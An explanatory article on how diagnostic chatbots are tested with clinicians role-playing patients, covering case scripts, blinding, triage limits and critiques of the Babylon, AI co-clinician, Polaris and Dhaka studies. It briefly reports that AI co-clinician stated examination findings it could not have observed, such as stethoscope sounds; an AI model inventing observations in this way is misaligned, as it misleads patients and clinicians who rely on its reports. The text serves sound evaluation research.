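# Testing diagnostic chatbots with clinicians playing the patient: study design, rater assignment and agreement

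## What does it mean for a clinician to play the patient?

A diagnostic chatbot is a program that interviews a person about symptoms, suggests what may be wrong and advises what to do next. Written exam questions don't test the interview, and an untested chatbot's mistakes could harm real patients. Several research groups have therefore adapted a method from medical schools by having healthy people pretend to be ill and talk to the chatbot. In some of these studies, the person is a doctor or nurse, called a *clinician actor*, who works from a written case and usually scores the conversation afterwards.

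### One encounter from start to finish

Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, had ten hospital residents (doctors still in specialist training) play patients over a video link. They spoke with AI co-clinician, a Google program that can see and hear the person it is talking to. The researchers published one of their 20 cases with its scoring form, so readers can follow a single *encounter*, which is one complete conversation between an actor and a chatbot or human doctor.

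The resident first reads the *case script*, the written description of the patient. Chris is a 32-year-old construction worker whose upper back and right shoulder have hurt for two weeks, since he lifted some heavy plywood. The pain is worse at night, and rest and ibuprofen have not helped. Chris has torn the supraspinatus, one of the four rotator cuff muscles, which steady and move the shoulder. The script also has rules on what to reveal and when. The resident must at first say vaguely that the pain is in the upper back, and may mention that lifting the arm makes it worse only when pressed.

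Then the resident opens the link on a laptop in a quiet room, hears the system's voice, reads a running transcript and complains of back pain. A system that examines only the spine will find nothing. A better one asks which movements hurt, learns that reaching overhead does, and examines the shoulder. In the case's sample dialogue, the doctor asks Chris to pick up a water bottle, hold the arm out at an angle and try to lift it. This is a version of the "empty can" test for a supraspinatus tear, and the resident responds by struggling to lift the arm and wincing. The resident shows this weakness only if the system asks for the test, as AI co-clinician did.

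The encounter ends with a diagnosis and some advice, and the resident scores it straight away. The form for this case has 14 items, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. One item covers the empty can test, and another covers whether the system distinguished shoulder pain from spinal pain. A third covers *red flags*, the symptoms or facts that point to a dangerous condition. Pain in the upper back can come from a heart attack or a tear in the aorta, so the system has to ask about chest pain and about past disease of the heart or blood vessels. Asking about only one of the two earns 1 point. The resident then rates the conversation from 1 to 5 on general qualities such as clarity and empathy, using the same questions for every case.

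The steps are much the same in a typed chat, except that the actor can't show physical signs such as wincing. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, tested AMIE, an earlier Google system, in typed chats with actors, who were told to finish within 20 minutes.

Scoring forms like these use medical terms such as *differential diagnosis*, the list of conditions that could explain what the patient reports, usually with the most likely first. For Chris, the list might be a rotator cuff tear, a muscle strain and a trapped nerve in the neck. Tu and colleagues asked both AMIE and the human doctors to list three to ten conditions.

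*Triage* is the decision about how soon a patient needs care, and where. In *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, Baker, Perov and colleagues (2020) studied a symptom checker from the British company Babylon Health. The checker chose among six answers: call an ambulance, go to the emergency department, see a GP within six hours, see a GP within a week, go to a pharmacy, or look after yourself. Advice is *under-triage* if it is less urgent than the case requires, and *over-triage* if it is more urgent. Chris should stay at home, so sending him to the emergency department would be over-triage.

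The *reference diagnosis* is the answer that the researchers fixed in advance and mark against, here the supraspinatus tear. The person who wrote the case chose it. A real patient in Chris's position might go home with painkillers and exercises and never learn for certain what he had torn. Tu and colleagues partly addressed this problem by giving each case a set of acceptable diagnoses in addition to the reference diagnosis.

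### Four jobs, often fewer than four people

Each encounter involves four jobs: writing the case, playing the patient, acting as the doctor, and scoring. All the case scripts and opening messages together form the study's *prompt set*. The chatbot acts as the doctor in most encounters, and human doctors do so in the comparison group.

Baker and colleagues used different people for each role. Independent practitioners wrote 100 cases, GPs played the patients, other GPs hired for the purpose acted as doctors, and three more doctors judged the resulting lists of diagnoses. However, some of the GPs who played patients and two of the three judges worked for the company, Babylon.

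Shah and colleagues had the same ten residents play the patients and score the consultations. Experienced physicians at two academic centres wrote the cases, and three physicians who did not know the diagnoses served as the human doctors. An advantage of this design is that the residents had the script, so they knew what there was to find and saw whether the system found it. But each score then depends on both the resident's acting and their judgement. For example, a resident might mention the overhead pain too early, which makes the case easier, and then give the chatbot a high mark for finding the tear. Investigators checked the recordings for faithful acting, but the scores still came only from the residents, and Shah and colleagues recommend using several reviewers in future.

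Other groups split the scoring between the people playing patients and a separate panel. In the AMIE study, the actors rated what a patient can judge, such as whether the doctor listened, and 33 specialist physicians graded the medical care afterwards. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) used the same split, with 32 psychiatrists playing patients and recording their impressions, and another 15 psychiatrists scoring the transcripts.

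### Where the method comes from

The neurologist Howard Barrows introduced the simulated patient in Los Angeles in 1963. UMass Chan Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient* traces the idea partly to a real patient in a specialist examination who disliked one candidate's rough manner and retaliated by moving an abnormal reflex from one foot to the other. Barrows reasoned that an actor could learn to fake signs too. He coached an artist's model, Rose McWilliams, to play "Patty Dugger", a paraplegic woman with multiple sclerosis, blindness in one eye and abnormal reflexes in both feet. McWilliams also filled in a checklist on every student, so the first simulated patient was also a *rater*, meaning someone who scores an encounter. Under Barrows's definition, which the Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) quotes, a skilled clinician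 should be unable to detect the simulation.

Ronald Harden built an examination around the same principle in Dundee in 1972. In the *objective structured clinical examination*, or OSCE, medical students move round a circuit of short stations, each with one task, and examiners mark them against a fixed list. *The Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* (2013), a guide for medical teachers, gives the original layout as 18 test stations of four and a half minutes each. In older examinations, students saw different real patients, often with nobody watching, so their grades depended partly on which patient they got. Harden wanted grades to depend as much as possible on the student alone. From early on, a doctor unknown to the students could play a patient, such as a 23-year-old nurse with asthma, and score their questions at the same time.

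Chatbot studies test a program in place of a student, but medical teachers validated their rating scales on human students. Shah and colleagues warn that these scales may miss a chatbot's safety failures.

### The same patient for every candidate

Harden's principle carries over to chatbots as the *crossover design*, in which every case goes through every *arm*, meaning each system or group of doctors being compared. In the AI co-clinician study, a resident who played Chris did so four times, once each with AI co-clinician, a stripped-down version of it, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and a human doctor. If Chris had gone to one system and a patient with angina to another, a gap in the scores might have come from the difference between a shoulder problem and a heart problem. Because an actor may become smoother or more bored with each performance, Shah and colleagues put the arms in random order so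 that no system would always get the first or the last one.

*Blinding* means keeping people unaware of which study arm they are dealing with, so that their hopes or prejudices cannot affect the scores. Tu and colleagues did not tell their actors whether they were chatting with AMIE or a doctor, and instructed AMIE and the doctors not to reveal their identity. The residents in the video study did not know which of the three AI systems they were talking to, but they did know when they were talking to a human doctor. Their opinions of AI could therefore have affected the comparison between AI and physicians, but could hardly have affected the one between AI co-clinician and GPT-Realtime.

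Researchers can also blind the raters, though this sometimes has drawbacks. Baker and colleagues made their doctors pick diagnoses from the list of conditions in the Babylon system, so that the wording would not reveal whether an answer came from a doctor or the system. The list always contained the correct disease, which may have helped the doctors, but it also kept them from giving fuller answers of their own.

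### Who else could play the patient

Clinicians are one choice among several.

| Who or what supplies the patient | What a study gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician actor | Close reading of the script; medical judgement when scoring | Lay wording and confusion; expensive working hours |
| Trained lay actor | Practised, repeatable performance in everyday language | Coaching time for every case; medical judgement when scoring |
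| Member of the public | The way people without training describe symptoms | Control over what each system hears |
| Patient simulated by a language model | Thousands of conversations at low cost | A body to examine; certainty that answers match the script |
| Fixed written questions | Identical input every time and easy marking | The interview itself |
| Real patient | Real illness, worry and stakes | Safety during the test; the chance to repeat a case in every arm |

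A good deal depends on how lay actors are trained. *The role of a lifetime in medical education* (2018), from the American College of Physicians, describes an actor in a teaching programme who played a widow in her fifties with newly developed diabetes who had just begun to date again. The actor improvised that the man was much younger and that she was having the time of her life. An alert student would start to think about a sexual history after hearing this, so the student never got to show any knowledge of diabetes. In a chatbot study, improvisation like this in one arm but not the others would spoil the comparison.

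People who are neither actors nor clinicians are easier to find. *DiagLink* (2026), which tested a system that assists both doctor and patient, recruited its 12 simulated patients through social media and word of mouth, and each studied a written scenario beforehand.

Language models can complete more patient conversations than human actors in the same time. Johri, Jeong and colleagues, in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, ran 10,000 conversations with simulated patients in 48 to 72 hours, and estimated that human actors would have needed about 500 hours. The quality of simulated patients depends on how they are built. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), two psychology experts interviewed two versions of the same 30 simulated patients. They flagged at least one error in 16 of 30 interviews when the model worked from the raw case alone, and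 in 4 of 30 when it worked from a profile with explicit controls on behaviour and disclosure.

Fixed questions are the cheapest way to test a chatbot, but they least resemble a consultation. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) notes that models now get near-perfect scores on medical licensing exams, but that these scores poorly reflect real practice. Testing an older generation of models, Johri and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 82% of multiple-choice cases correctly when it could read the whole case, but 63% when it had to get the facts by questioning a simulated patient.

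### Why studies choose clinicians

Baker and colleagues used GPs to play the patients, whereas an earlier Babylon study had used professional actors. Baker and colleagues gave up some of the realism of a layperson to get a more exact interpretation of the case. Chris's script shows why this could matter. The resident has to report that the pain began with lifting plywood, but also deny any trauma. A doctor will probably take "trauma" to mean a fall or a blow and see no conflict. A lay actor asked "Did you injure yourself?" could reasonably answer either way, so two systems might get different answers for the same case.

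The actors in the psychiatric intake study needed judgement as well as vocabulary, because they had to decide during the conversation whether a question was good enough to make the patient disclose a withheld fact. The researchers also wanted experts to score the communication afterwards.

Shah and colleagues argued for clinician actors for a different reason, that portraying physical signs correctly across many diseases takes medical knowledge. Some signs appear only on request, like Chris's weak arm, or the catch in the breath when a patient with gallbladder disease presses under the right ribs and inhales. Others, such as laboured breathing, are apparent from the start. This reason holds only where the system has a camera or a microphone. For a text chatbot, the case for clinician actors rests on how well they read the script and how well they score.

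The need to show physical signs is also a weaker reason to use clinicians as patients than it seems. Barrows's first simulated patient was an artist's model. ACP quotes a medical educator who says that standardized patients can show neurological and psychiatric symptoms but not a heart murmur or pneumonia, and a doctor cannot produce a murmur at will either. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), a video study of AMIE, researchers trained 15 professional actors aged 20 to 75 to display physical cues and carry out guided examinations. Using residents instead of actors therefore mainly reduces the coaching needed.

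Clinicians' training also affects how they play the patient. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the residents followed examination instructions very precisely and probably used clinical vocabulary. They also cite a separate trial in which real patients rated a chatbot's empathy considerably lower than actors had. They recommend that future studies use professional actors and check that different actors play a case the same way.

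## What studies of this kind have been done, and what did they find?

Doctors played patients to test diagnostic software before chatbots ran on large language models. Babylon tested its symptom checker this way in June 2018, and Google used the same method to test its video system, AI co-clinician, in a study published in May 2026. Babylon's software performed about as well as doctors, and Google's performed much worse than them. Much of that difference comes from what the researchers chose to score.

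### A symptom checker from before language models

Babylon's checker was a *Bayesian network*, a model that uses probabilities to link risk factors to diseases and diseases to symptoms. The company took the probabilities from health statistics and medical experts. After each answer, the program recalculated how likely every disease was and chose the next question that would best confirm or rule out the remaining candidates.

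For each possible piece of triage advice, the program multiplied the probability of each disease by the harm the advice would do if the patient had that disease, then added up the results. It added a penalty for urgent options to discourage over-triage and chose the advice with the lowest total. In an invented example, a man with chest pain has a 5% chance of a heart attack, which would do 100 units of harm if he stayed at home and 10 if he called an ambulance. The expected harm is 5 units at home and 0.5 with an ambulance. If the penalty for an ambulance is 2 units, the totals are 5 and 2.5, so the advice is to call one. At a 1% chance, the totals are 1 and 2.1, so the advice is to stay at home. Fixed rules overrode this calculation for certain red flags.

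The company had used actors in an earlier test with 102 cases. Its checker gave the right triage advice in 90.2% of cases, compared with about 75% for doctors and nurses. According to IE CGC's *Case Study 1 Babylon Health*, a university case study of the company, the researchers suspected that the human scores were low partly because the actors had strayed from the script.

In the 2018 test, each GP took a case to the checker and to every doctor working in that round before starting the next. The checker was used on all 100 cases. Seven doctors each saw between 47 and 78 cases, for a total of 396 consultations.

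Baker and colleagues first measured how often each list of diagnoses included the disease in the script. The checker's list included it in 80.0% of cases, and the doctors' lists included it in 83.9% on average. Because a longer list is more likely to include the right disease, the researchers also calculated the share of listed conditions that were correct. It was 44.4% for the checker and 43.6% for the doctors, so neither got its score by listing dozens of diseases.

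The doctors' scores ranged from 64.1% to 93.8%, and six of the seven did better than the checker. The lowest-scoring doctor also saw the most cases, and the other six averaged 87.3%. With only seven doctors, one doctor's results can determine whether the software appears to perform as well as doctors or somewhat worse.

For triage, a senior doctor set the least urgent and most urgent acceptable advice for each case. Advice counted as safe if it was at least as urgent as the lower limit, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 100%. The checker's advice was safe in 97.0% of cases and the doctors' in 93.1%. The two were nearly equal on the stricter test of staying within both limits, at 90.0% for the checker and 90.5% for the doctors.

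The checker under-triaged three patients in 100, and four more mistakes would have erased its small lead on safety. When three of Babylon's own GPs set the limits instead, the checker's safety score fell to between 81% and 90%, but stayed above the doctors' average each time.

### What critics made of the Babylon result

Babylon posted a first version of its results in 2018. Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018) published their criticism in *The Lancet* that November, under the title *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*. The public was already using Babylon's software. Undark's article *Medical Advice From a Bot* reports that the company counted more than 1.7 million uses. Wong, a lecturer in health-care AI, told Undark that developers can build and change such tools very quickly, but that "the potential effects that they have are huge".

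Babylon's researchers, Baker and colleagues, responded indirectly in the 2020 journal version, citing the letter when they called for testing in stages, from early observational studies through randomised trials to monitoring in everyday use. They also accepted that their results "cannot be directly interpreted with respect to real-world accuracy and safety". One reason was that their cases mixed common and rare diseases without regard to how often each occurs. When they gave common diseases more weight, the checker improved relative to the doctors. Some doctors' scores dropped considerably, in one case because the doctor had missed a single very common disease.

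The study's design and authorship are further reasons for caution. Every case involved a disease that the checker already covered, so the study didn't test it on diseases it couldn't name. GPs rather than laypeople answered the checker's questions. Eight of the paper's nine authors were current or former Babylon employees. None of this makes the 80.0% wrong, but it measures how the checker performed on typical cases of diseases it covered, as described by doctors.

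The researchers partly addressed the concern about using cases written in-house by also testing the checker on 30 cases published by another group. The checker ranked the correct disease first in 70.0% of these cases and in its top three in 96.7%, compared with 75.3% and 90.3% for three doctors. The researchers still left out children's diseases, skin diseases and tetanus because the checker did not cover them.

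### Four arms on video

In the AI co-clinician study, residents acted out 20 cases in each of four arms, and second actors repeated ten of those cases in every arm. This gave 30 encounters per arm and 120 in total.

AI co-clinician consists of two programs. The *Talker* holds the conversation. The *Clinical Planner* works in the background, where it tracks symptoms and possible diagnoses and gives the Talker instructions, for example to examine a joint before moving on. The stripped-down version in the study was the Talker alone, so the researchers could see what the Planner contributed.

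The table gives the average share of the available points that each arm earned on the scoring forms written for the individual cases.

| | Physicians | AI co-clinician | GPT-Realtime | Talker alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole form | 85.3% | 68.8% | 34.8% | 25.2% |
| Triage | 91.7% | 91.7% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| History taking | 93.4% | 80.0% | 48.3% | 36.8% |
| Clinical reasoning | 90.0% | 75.0% | 38.3% | 26.7% |
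| Physical examination | 73.2% | 51.5% | 17.8% | 8.6% |

The physicians scored 16.5 points higher overall than AI co-clinician, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two totals do not overlap (81.1 to 89.0 versus 63.8 to 73.7). Removing the Planner lowered AI co-clinician's score by more than 43 points, to below that of GPT-Realtime. Residents commented that the Talker on its own kept encounters short and left most of the diagnostic work to doctors the patient would see in person.

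Triage was the only domain in which AI co-clinician equalled the physicians, with both scoring 91.7%. Chris's form has a single triage item, worth 2 points. If the other forms do too, each side lost only five of 60 possible points across 30 encounters. A system can also triage correctly after a poor consultation. In a case of unstable angina, chest pain that can precede a heart attack, AI co-clinician ended the conversation early and insisted that the patient go to the emergency room. That was the right destination, but the system did not recommend an ECG or any other specific next test.

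When Shah and colleagues reviewed the recordings, they found that AI co-clinician sometimes reported examination findings that nobody could have observed, including sounds heard through a stethoscope. They call this "contextual completion", in which the system fills in what a patient with the suspected disease would probably show. In another case, the system, which has no finger, tried to test a patient's eye movements by saying "follow my finger".

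The physicians and GPT-Realtime were not quite typical of their kinds. The three physicians worked at academic hospitals and knew that the researchers were comparing them with AI, so they probably took more care than usual. The August 2025 version of GPT-Realtime could not take in continuous video, so the researchers let it request still images instead. This workaround may partly explain its 17.8% score for physical examination. The researchers also repeated a few encounters after technical failures (the paper says four in one place and five in another), so the scores don't reflect those failures, though a real patient would experience a dropped call as part of the service.

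### "Matched or beat" in 68 of 140

AI co-clinician and the physicians were scored in seven domains on each of 20 cases, which gives 140 comparisons, such as history taking in the shoulder case or triage in the angina case. The physicians scored higher in 72, the two were equal in 49, and AI co-clinician scored higher in 19.

The Decoder's news report *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* states that the system "matched or beat" primary care physicians in 68 of 140 areas. This is correct, but it sounds like an even contest because it counts 49 ties along with the system's 19 wins. Counted the same way, the physicians matched or beat the system in 121 areas. Of the 91 areas that weren't tied, the physicians won 72, or 79%.

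Ties are also easy to get on these forms. In Chris's case, four of the seven domains have only one item each, so they can only be scored 0, 1 or 2. Two doctors who both forget to explain the injury tie at 0, and that tie counts the same as one between two excellent explanations. Counting wins also ignores how large each win was. The overall scores of 85.3% and 68.8% are the better summary because they avoid both problems.

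The win over GPT-5.4 reported in the headline comes from a different test, in which doctors compared written answers to 98 clinical questions and nobody played a patient.

### Seventeen opinions from Dhaka

*Towards Explainable Conversational AI for Early Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (Tabassum and Kaiser, 2025) describes a much smaller project, in which doctors tried a chatbot and were then asked what they thought of it. Tabassum and Kaiser built the chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4o to cover 14 conditions, including dengue fever and depression. It asks up to 20 questions, shows the three most likely conditions with a confidence figure for each, and then asks for laboratory results.

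For a revised version of the paper, the researchers surveyed hospital physicians in Dhaka between 11 and 20 June 2026. They screened 30, excluded 10 who had less than six years of experience, and approached the other 20 in person. All agreed to take part, and 17 finished. Each physician used the chatbot in a simulated scenario and then answered 18 questions about it on a scale from 1 to 5.

The average score for each question ranged from 4.06 to 4.41. Of the 306 answers, ten were a 3 and the rest were a 4 or a 5. The physicians were more guarded about whether the system could have a future in health care, with six answering "Yes" and 11 "Possibly".

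These numbers measure something different from those in the AI co-clinician study, which all look worse. Each physician filled in one form about the chatbot as a whole, so the answers can't be traced to particular diseases, and the chatbot was much worse at some diseases than at others. When Tabassum and Kaiser also ran it on 84 synthetic patients, it ranked the right condition first in about 90% of cases. It was right every time for migraine and asthma, but only half the time for hepatitis B and a third of the time for viral fever. In the physicians' ratings, 16 of the 17 gave the plausibility of its top predictions a 4 or a 5, but a physician who happened to try migraine would have had no reason to rate it lower.

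Finding the weak spots through role-play would have required each physician to play all 14 conditions and score each one separately, producing 238 scored conversations instead of 17 questionnaires. Scoring by case allowed Shah and colleagues to see, for instance, that their system did badly at examining a patient with shingles but took a good history in several other cases.

The 306 answers are also closer to 17 independent observations, because a physician who likes a chatbot will tend to rate it highly on most of the 18 questions. The physicians didn't rate a second chatbot or a human doctor, so there is nothing to compare the 4.2 rating with. Tabassum and Kaiser acknowledge that the physicians may have been polite because they knew the research team had built the system. The survey is reasonable evidence that experienced doctors found the chatbot pleasant and sensible to use, but very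 weak evidence that it is safe.

### Nurses as callers

The largest tests come from the company Hippocratic AI. Its system, Polaris, telephones patients to talk about their medicines, diet and test results, but does not diagnose. For the paper *Polaris*, Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues (2024) recruited more than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians to play the patients, and analysed over 3,475 calls. The researchers gave each participant a patient's background and a scenario, and encouraged them to add detail from their own experience with patients. This adds more variety than a strict script, but two participants with the same case may present Polaris with quite different problems.

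Sixty of the nurses, chosen at random, also spoke to human nurses who had the same background information and goals for the call. The sixty rated Polaris and the human nurses about equally on whether the caller had been as effective as a nurse (85.7% and 87.3%). Polaris scored much higher on getting to know the patient as a person (78.4% against 57.6%). In 96.9% of ratings, nurses reported that Polaris had said nothing incorrect, against 81.2% for the human nurses.

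These results don't show that Polaris is safer than a nurse. The callers knew when they were talking to an AI, and the human arm was far smaller. The researchers also dropped the ratings of anyone whose first conversations ran to fewer than 20 turns, or about four minutes. Some of those callers were presumably careless, but others may have given up because the system was going wrong, and excluding them would make it look better. Nurses judged that 0.04% of Polaris's calls and none of the human nurses' calls could have caused severe harm, but a problem that rare would probably not show up among 60 callers.

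A narrower test in the same paper has a stronger design because the callers followed a plan, other people did the scoring, and each call had a right answer. Nurses phoned in as patients and misnamed their drugs in ways the researchers had prepared, and a separate team of nurses judged whether the system identified the drug the patient meant. Polaris succeeded in 96% of cases and GPT-4 in 91%.

Hippocratic AI has since done much larger tests. Bhimani (2025), in *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, reported that 6,234 clinicians had evaluated 307,038 calls, and that the rate of correct advice rose from 96.79% in the first version of Polaris to 99.38% in the third. The rate of potential severe harm rose from 0.06% in the first version to 0.10% in the second, even though overall accuracy improved, and then fell to 0.00% in the third. Bhimani, the company's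 chief medical officer, describes the clinicians as evaluators and does not specify who played the patients.

### The designs compared

| | Babylon | AI co-clinician | Dhaka survey | Polaris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who played the patients | GPs, some of them Babylon employees | 10 residents | 17 physicians | Over 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians |
| Cases | 100 | 20 | A simulated scenario; the chatbot covers 14 conditions | Patient backgrounds with improvised detail |
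| Encounters | 100 with the checker, 396 with doctors | 120, in four arms | 17 physicians' trials, one questionnaire each | Over 3,475 calls with Polaris |
| Comparison group | Seven doctors | Three physicians and two other AI systems | None | Human nurses, for 60 callers |
| Scorers | Three judges, plus a check against the script | The residents who played the patients | The physicians who tried it | The callers |
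| Double-rating | Yes, by several judges | 10 of 20 cases, by repeated enactment | None | None; staff reviewed calls that callers flagged |
| Who paid or ran it | Babylon staff ran it | Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid | No specific grant | Hippocratic AI ran it |

In every column of the table, the system's developers also organised its test. Of the four, only Babylon had people other than the patient actors do the scoring, and it employed most of those judges. Google changed this arrangement in its video study of AMIE. It reports that clinical evaluators assessed the consultations and patient actors gave their own preferences.

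The choice of what to score affected the results at least as much as the choice of scorer. Baker and colleagues scored the list of diagnoses and the triage advice given at the end of the consultation. If Shah and colleagues had scored only triage, they too would have reported that their system, AI co-clinician, was level with physicians. On their general 1-to-5 questions, it was also fairly close on the list of diagnoses (73.3% against 84.2% for physicians) and the treatment plan (81.7% against 90.0%). It fell much further behind on the steps that lead up to those answers, such as asking about past illnesses (39.2% against 92.5%). In a scripted case, a system can skip that question and still name the right disease, because the case writer has usually put the decisive clue somewhere else.

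## What should the cases and prompts contain?

Case writers can prevent this by having the patient reveal a decisive fact only if the system asks the question they want to test, so that a system that skips the question gets the case wrong. Before they write scripts, they have to choose the diseases and decide what advice will count as correct.

### Choosing cases with a grid

One way to choose cases is to list complaints down the side of a grid and levels of urgency across the top, then assign a different kind of patient to each cell. Here is part of an invented grid.

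| Complaint | Home care | Doctor within days | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain | Muscle strain, man of 25 | Possible cancer in the spine, man of 71 | Spinal infection, woman of 36 who injects drugs |
| Headache | Tension headache, student of 19 | Headache from overusing painkillers, woman of 45 | Meningitis, man of 22 |
| Chest pain | Strained chest muscle, woman of 30 | Stable angina, man of 62 | Heart attack without crushing pain, woman of 68 with diabetes |

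The three patients in each row start with much the same complaint, so a chatbot has to ask questions to tell them apart. *Accuracy of Prospective Assessments of 4 Large Language Model Chatbot Responses* (Yau, Saadat and colleagues, 2024) used ten common emergency complaints chosen on the same principle, each with both harmless and serious causes. The chatbots of the time were inconsistent about explaining when to seek care.

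Cases in the home-care column show whether the system sends everybody to hospital, and those in the emergency column show whether it under-triages. The grid should include common diseases because most users will have one of them, and rare dangerous diseases because mistakes on those do the most harm. Some cases should also be ambiguous, with two neighbouring levels of urgency both reasonable. For example, a patient whose calf is swollen after a long flight may have a blood clot.

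A grid of the cases makes gaps easy to see. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Only two of their 30 scenarios were clear emergencies, while 12 lay on the border between an emergency and a doctor's visit within 48 hours. Shah and colleagues included no patients whose symptoms would pass on their own, so their study can't show whether AI co-clinician would alarm a healthy person. Baker and colleagues gave every patient a single undiagnosed disease, though real patients may have two.

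With 20 cases, a study could cover six complaints at three levels of urgency and add two ambiguous cases, but it could not also vary the patient within each cell. If a chatbot misses the heart attack in the grid above, the cause may be the disease, the patient's age or her diabetes, and the study would have to rerun the case with a different patient to find out. Testing every combination, however, soon requires too many prompts. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 disorders with 518 invented patients, 48 writing styles and other features. This produced 3.2 million prompts, but the study collected about 29,000 answers.

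### Fixing the right answers first

Before the first conversation, the researchers need to write down the reference diagnosis, any other acceptable diagnoses, and the least and most urgent advice they will accept. If they decide afterwards, they will already know what the system advised, and a fluent explanation can make poor advice look reasonable.

In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, one of the researchers gathered clinical guidelines for every scenario, and three physicians independently chose an urgency level from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). The physicians agreed closely, and for half the cases they accepted two neighbouring levels.

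The main result, that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses), depended largely on one case. Of the 33 under-triaged responses, 28 concerned a 36-year-old with asthma who was still wheezing after using an inhaler four times. The physicians required the emergency department, but ChatGPT Health usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reran the cases on other models. Their reviewing physician disagreed that only the emergency department was acceptable for the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences. If both levels had been acceptable, the case would not have counted as a clear emergency, leaving 5 under-triaged responses out of 32, or 16%. One doctor's opinion doesn't overturn a standard based on guidelines,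 but it is a good reason to publish the limits and recalculate the results under other doctors' limits, as Baker and colleagues did.

### What goes into a script

Each Babylon case script listed the patient's details and first complaint, then the facts to offer if the doctor or chatbot asked an open question such as "Tell me more", and then the facts to reveal only in reply to a direct question.

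The AI co-clinician templates added examination findings, thresholds for sending the patient to hospital, and a few dangerous alternative diagnoses that the system could exclude only by asking about them. The examination findings included a scripted response to each movement the patient might have to perform. The case writers tied every withheld fact to a decision, such as whether the patient needs emergency care; withholding facts that affect no decision only makes the interview longer.

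The actor will also face questions that the case writer did not foresee. *The social and behavioral influences (SBI) study* sent trained actors to doctors as cancer patients in pain and gave the actors a long script of likely questions with suitable answers. No script covers everything, so actors also need a default answer. They also need a rule for questions that ask about several symptoms at once. When AI co-clinician asked one such question in a case of myasthenia gravis, a disease that tires the muscles, the actor forgot to mention trouble with chewing. The system returned to the point later, but another system might have treated the omission as a "no".

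In the invented script below, Leah has an infection in her lower spine, and an abscess there could press on the nerves and paralyse her. The hidden facts are red flags that Shah and colleagues required systems to ask about in a back pain case.

| Part of the script | Content |
|---|---|
| Patient | Leah, 36, a restaurant cook |
| Reference diagnosis | Infection of the spine, with or without an abscess |
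| Acceptable triage | From "go to the emergency department today" to "call an ambulance" |
| Opening message, word for word | "My lower back has been killing me for ten days. What can I do about it?" |
| Volunteer in the first reply | She lifts heavy stockpots at work and thinks she has strained something. |
| Give on an open question | The pain is constant, getting worse and wakes her at night. Ibuprofen barely helps. |
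| Give only if asked about fever, chills or sweats | She has been shivering at night, and her temperature was 38.4 °C yesterday. |
| Give only if asked about recreational drugs or injecting | She has injected heroin for a year, most recently two weeks ago. A question about "medicines" gets only ibuprofen. |
| Deny if asked | A fall, cancer, weak or numb legs, numbness around the groin, trouble controlling bladder or bowels |
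| Examination, on video only | She winces when she presses the middle of her lower spine. She can walk on her heels and toes. |
| Question about several things at once | Answer every part. |
| Question the script does not cover | Deny other symptoms. Say "I don't know" about test results and family illnesses. Invent only harmless personal details, and reuse them in every arm. |
| Ending | If the advice is unclear, ask "So where should I go, and how soon?" Never suggest a diagnosis. |

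Doctors could reasonably disagree about the triage limit here. The supplement to Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper lists a related case, low back pain with general signs of illness, for which the physicians chose a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. Telling Leah to see a doctor tomorrow would meet that standard, but it counts as under-triage in this case.

### Two conversations with Leah

In one conversation, the chatbot asks when the pain began and what Leah was doing at the time, and she describes the stockpots. It asks whether the pain runs down her legs, whether they feel weak or numb, and whether she has trouble passing urine. She says no to each. The chatbot diagnoses a muscle strain and suggests heat, ibuprofen and a visit to her doctor if she is no better in two weeks. The conversation looks careful because the chatbot asked sensible questions about pressure on the nerves, but it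 missed the infection.

In another conversation, the chatbot asks the same questions, then asks whether Leah has had a fever or chills. She tells it about the shivering and her temperature of 38.4 °C. The chatbot explains that bacteria can reach the spine through the blood, and asks whether she has ever injected drugs. She hesitates and says that she has. The chatbot tells her to go to the emergency department today and to mention the fever and the drug injection, because the doctors will probably want blood tests and an MRI scan.

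The actor followed the same rules both times, so the difference in outcome comes from the chatbots' questions.

### Pasted prompts or free conversation

Researchers can also write each question once and paste it word for word into every chatbot, which lets others repeat the test. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) put 222 short questions, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", to four chatbots from 2024. Physicians judged 21.6% of the best chatbot's answers problematic, compared with 43.2% of the worst one's.

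One of the faults they could mark was "missing history taking", such as answering a question about period bleeding without asking whether the patient had already gone through menopause. A pasted question can therefore show whether a chatbot asks for more information, but not what it does with the reply. Leah's case wouldn't work as a single pasted message. If the message mentioned the fever and the injecting, the chatbot wouldn't need to ask about them, and if it left them out, no chatbot could find out about them.

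Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that chatbots often treat a pasted message as the start of a conversation. Of 720 prose answers, 60% contained advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% included a direct question to the patient. They call for tests in which the chatbot can ask questions and receive scripted replies.

A clinician actor with a script like Leah's provides such a test, though it is less repeatable. One chatbot may ask about drugs first and another about work, so they don't receive identical information. In a typed chat, the actor can at least paste the same opening message in every arm, then answer freely within the rules.

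### Sixteen versions of every case

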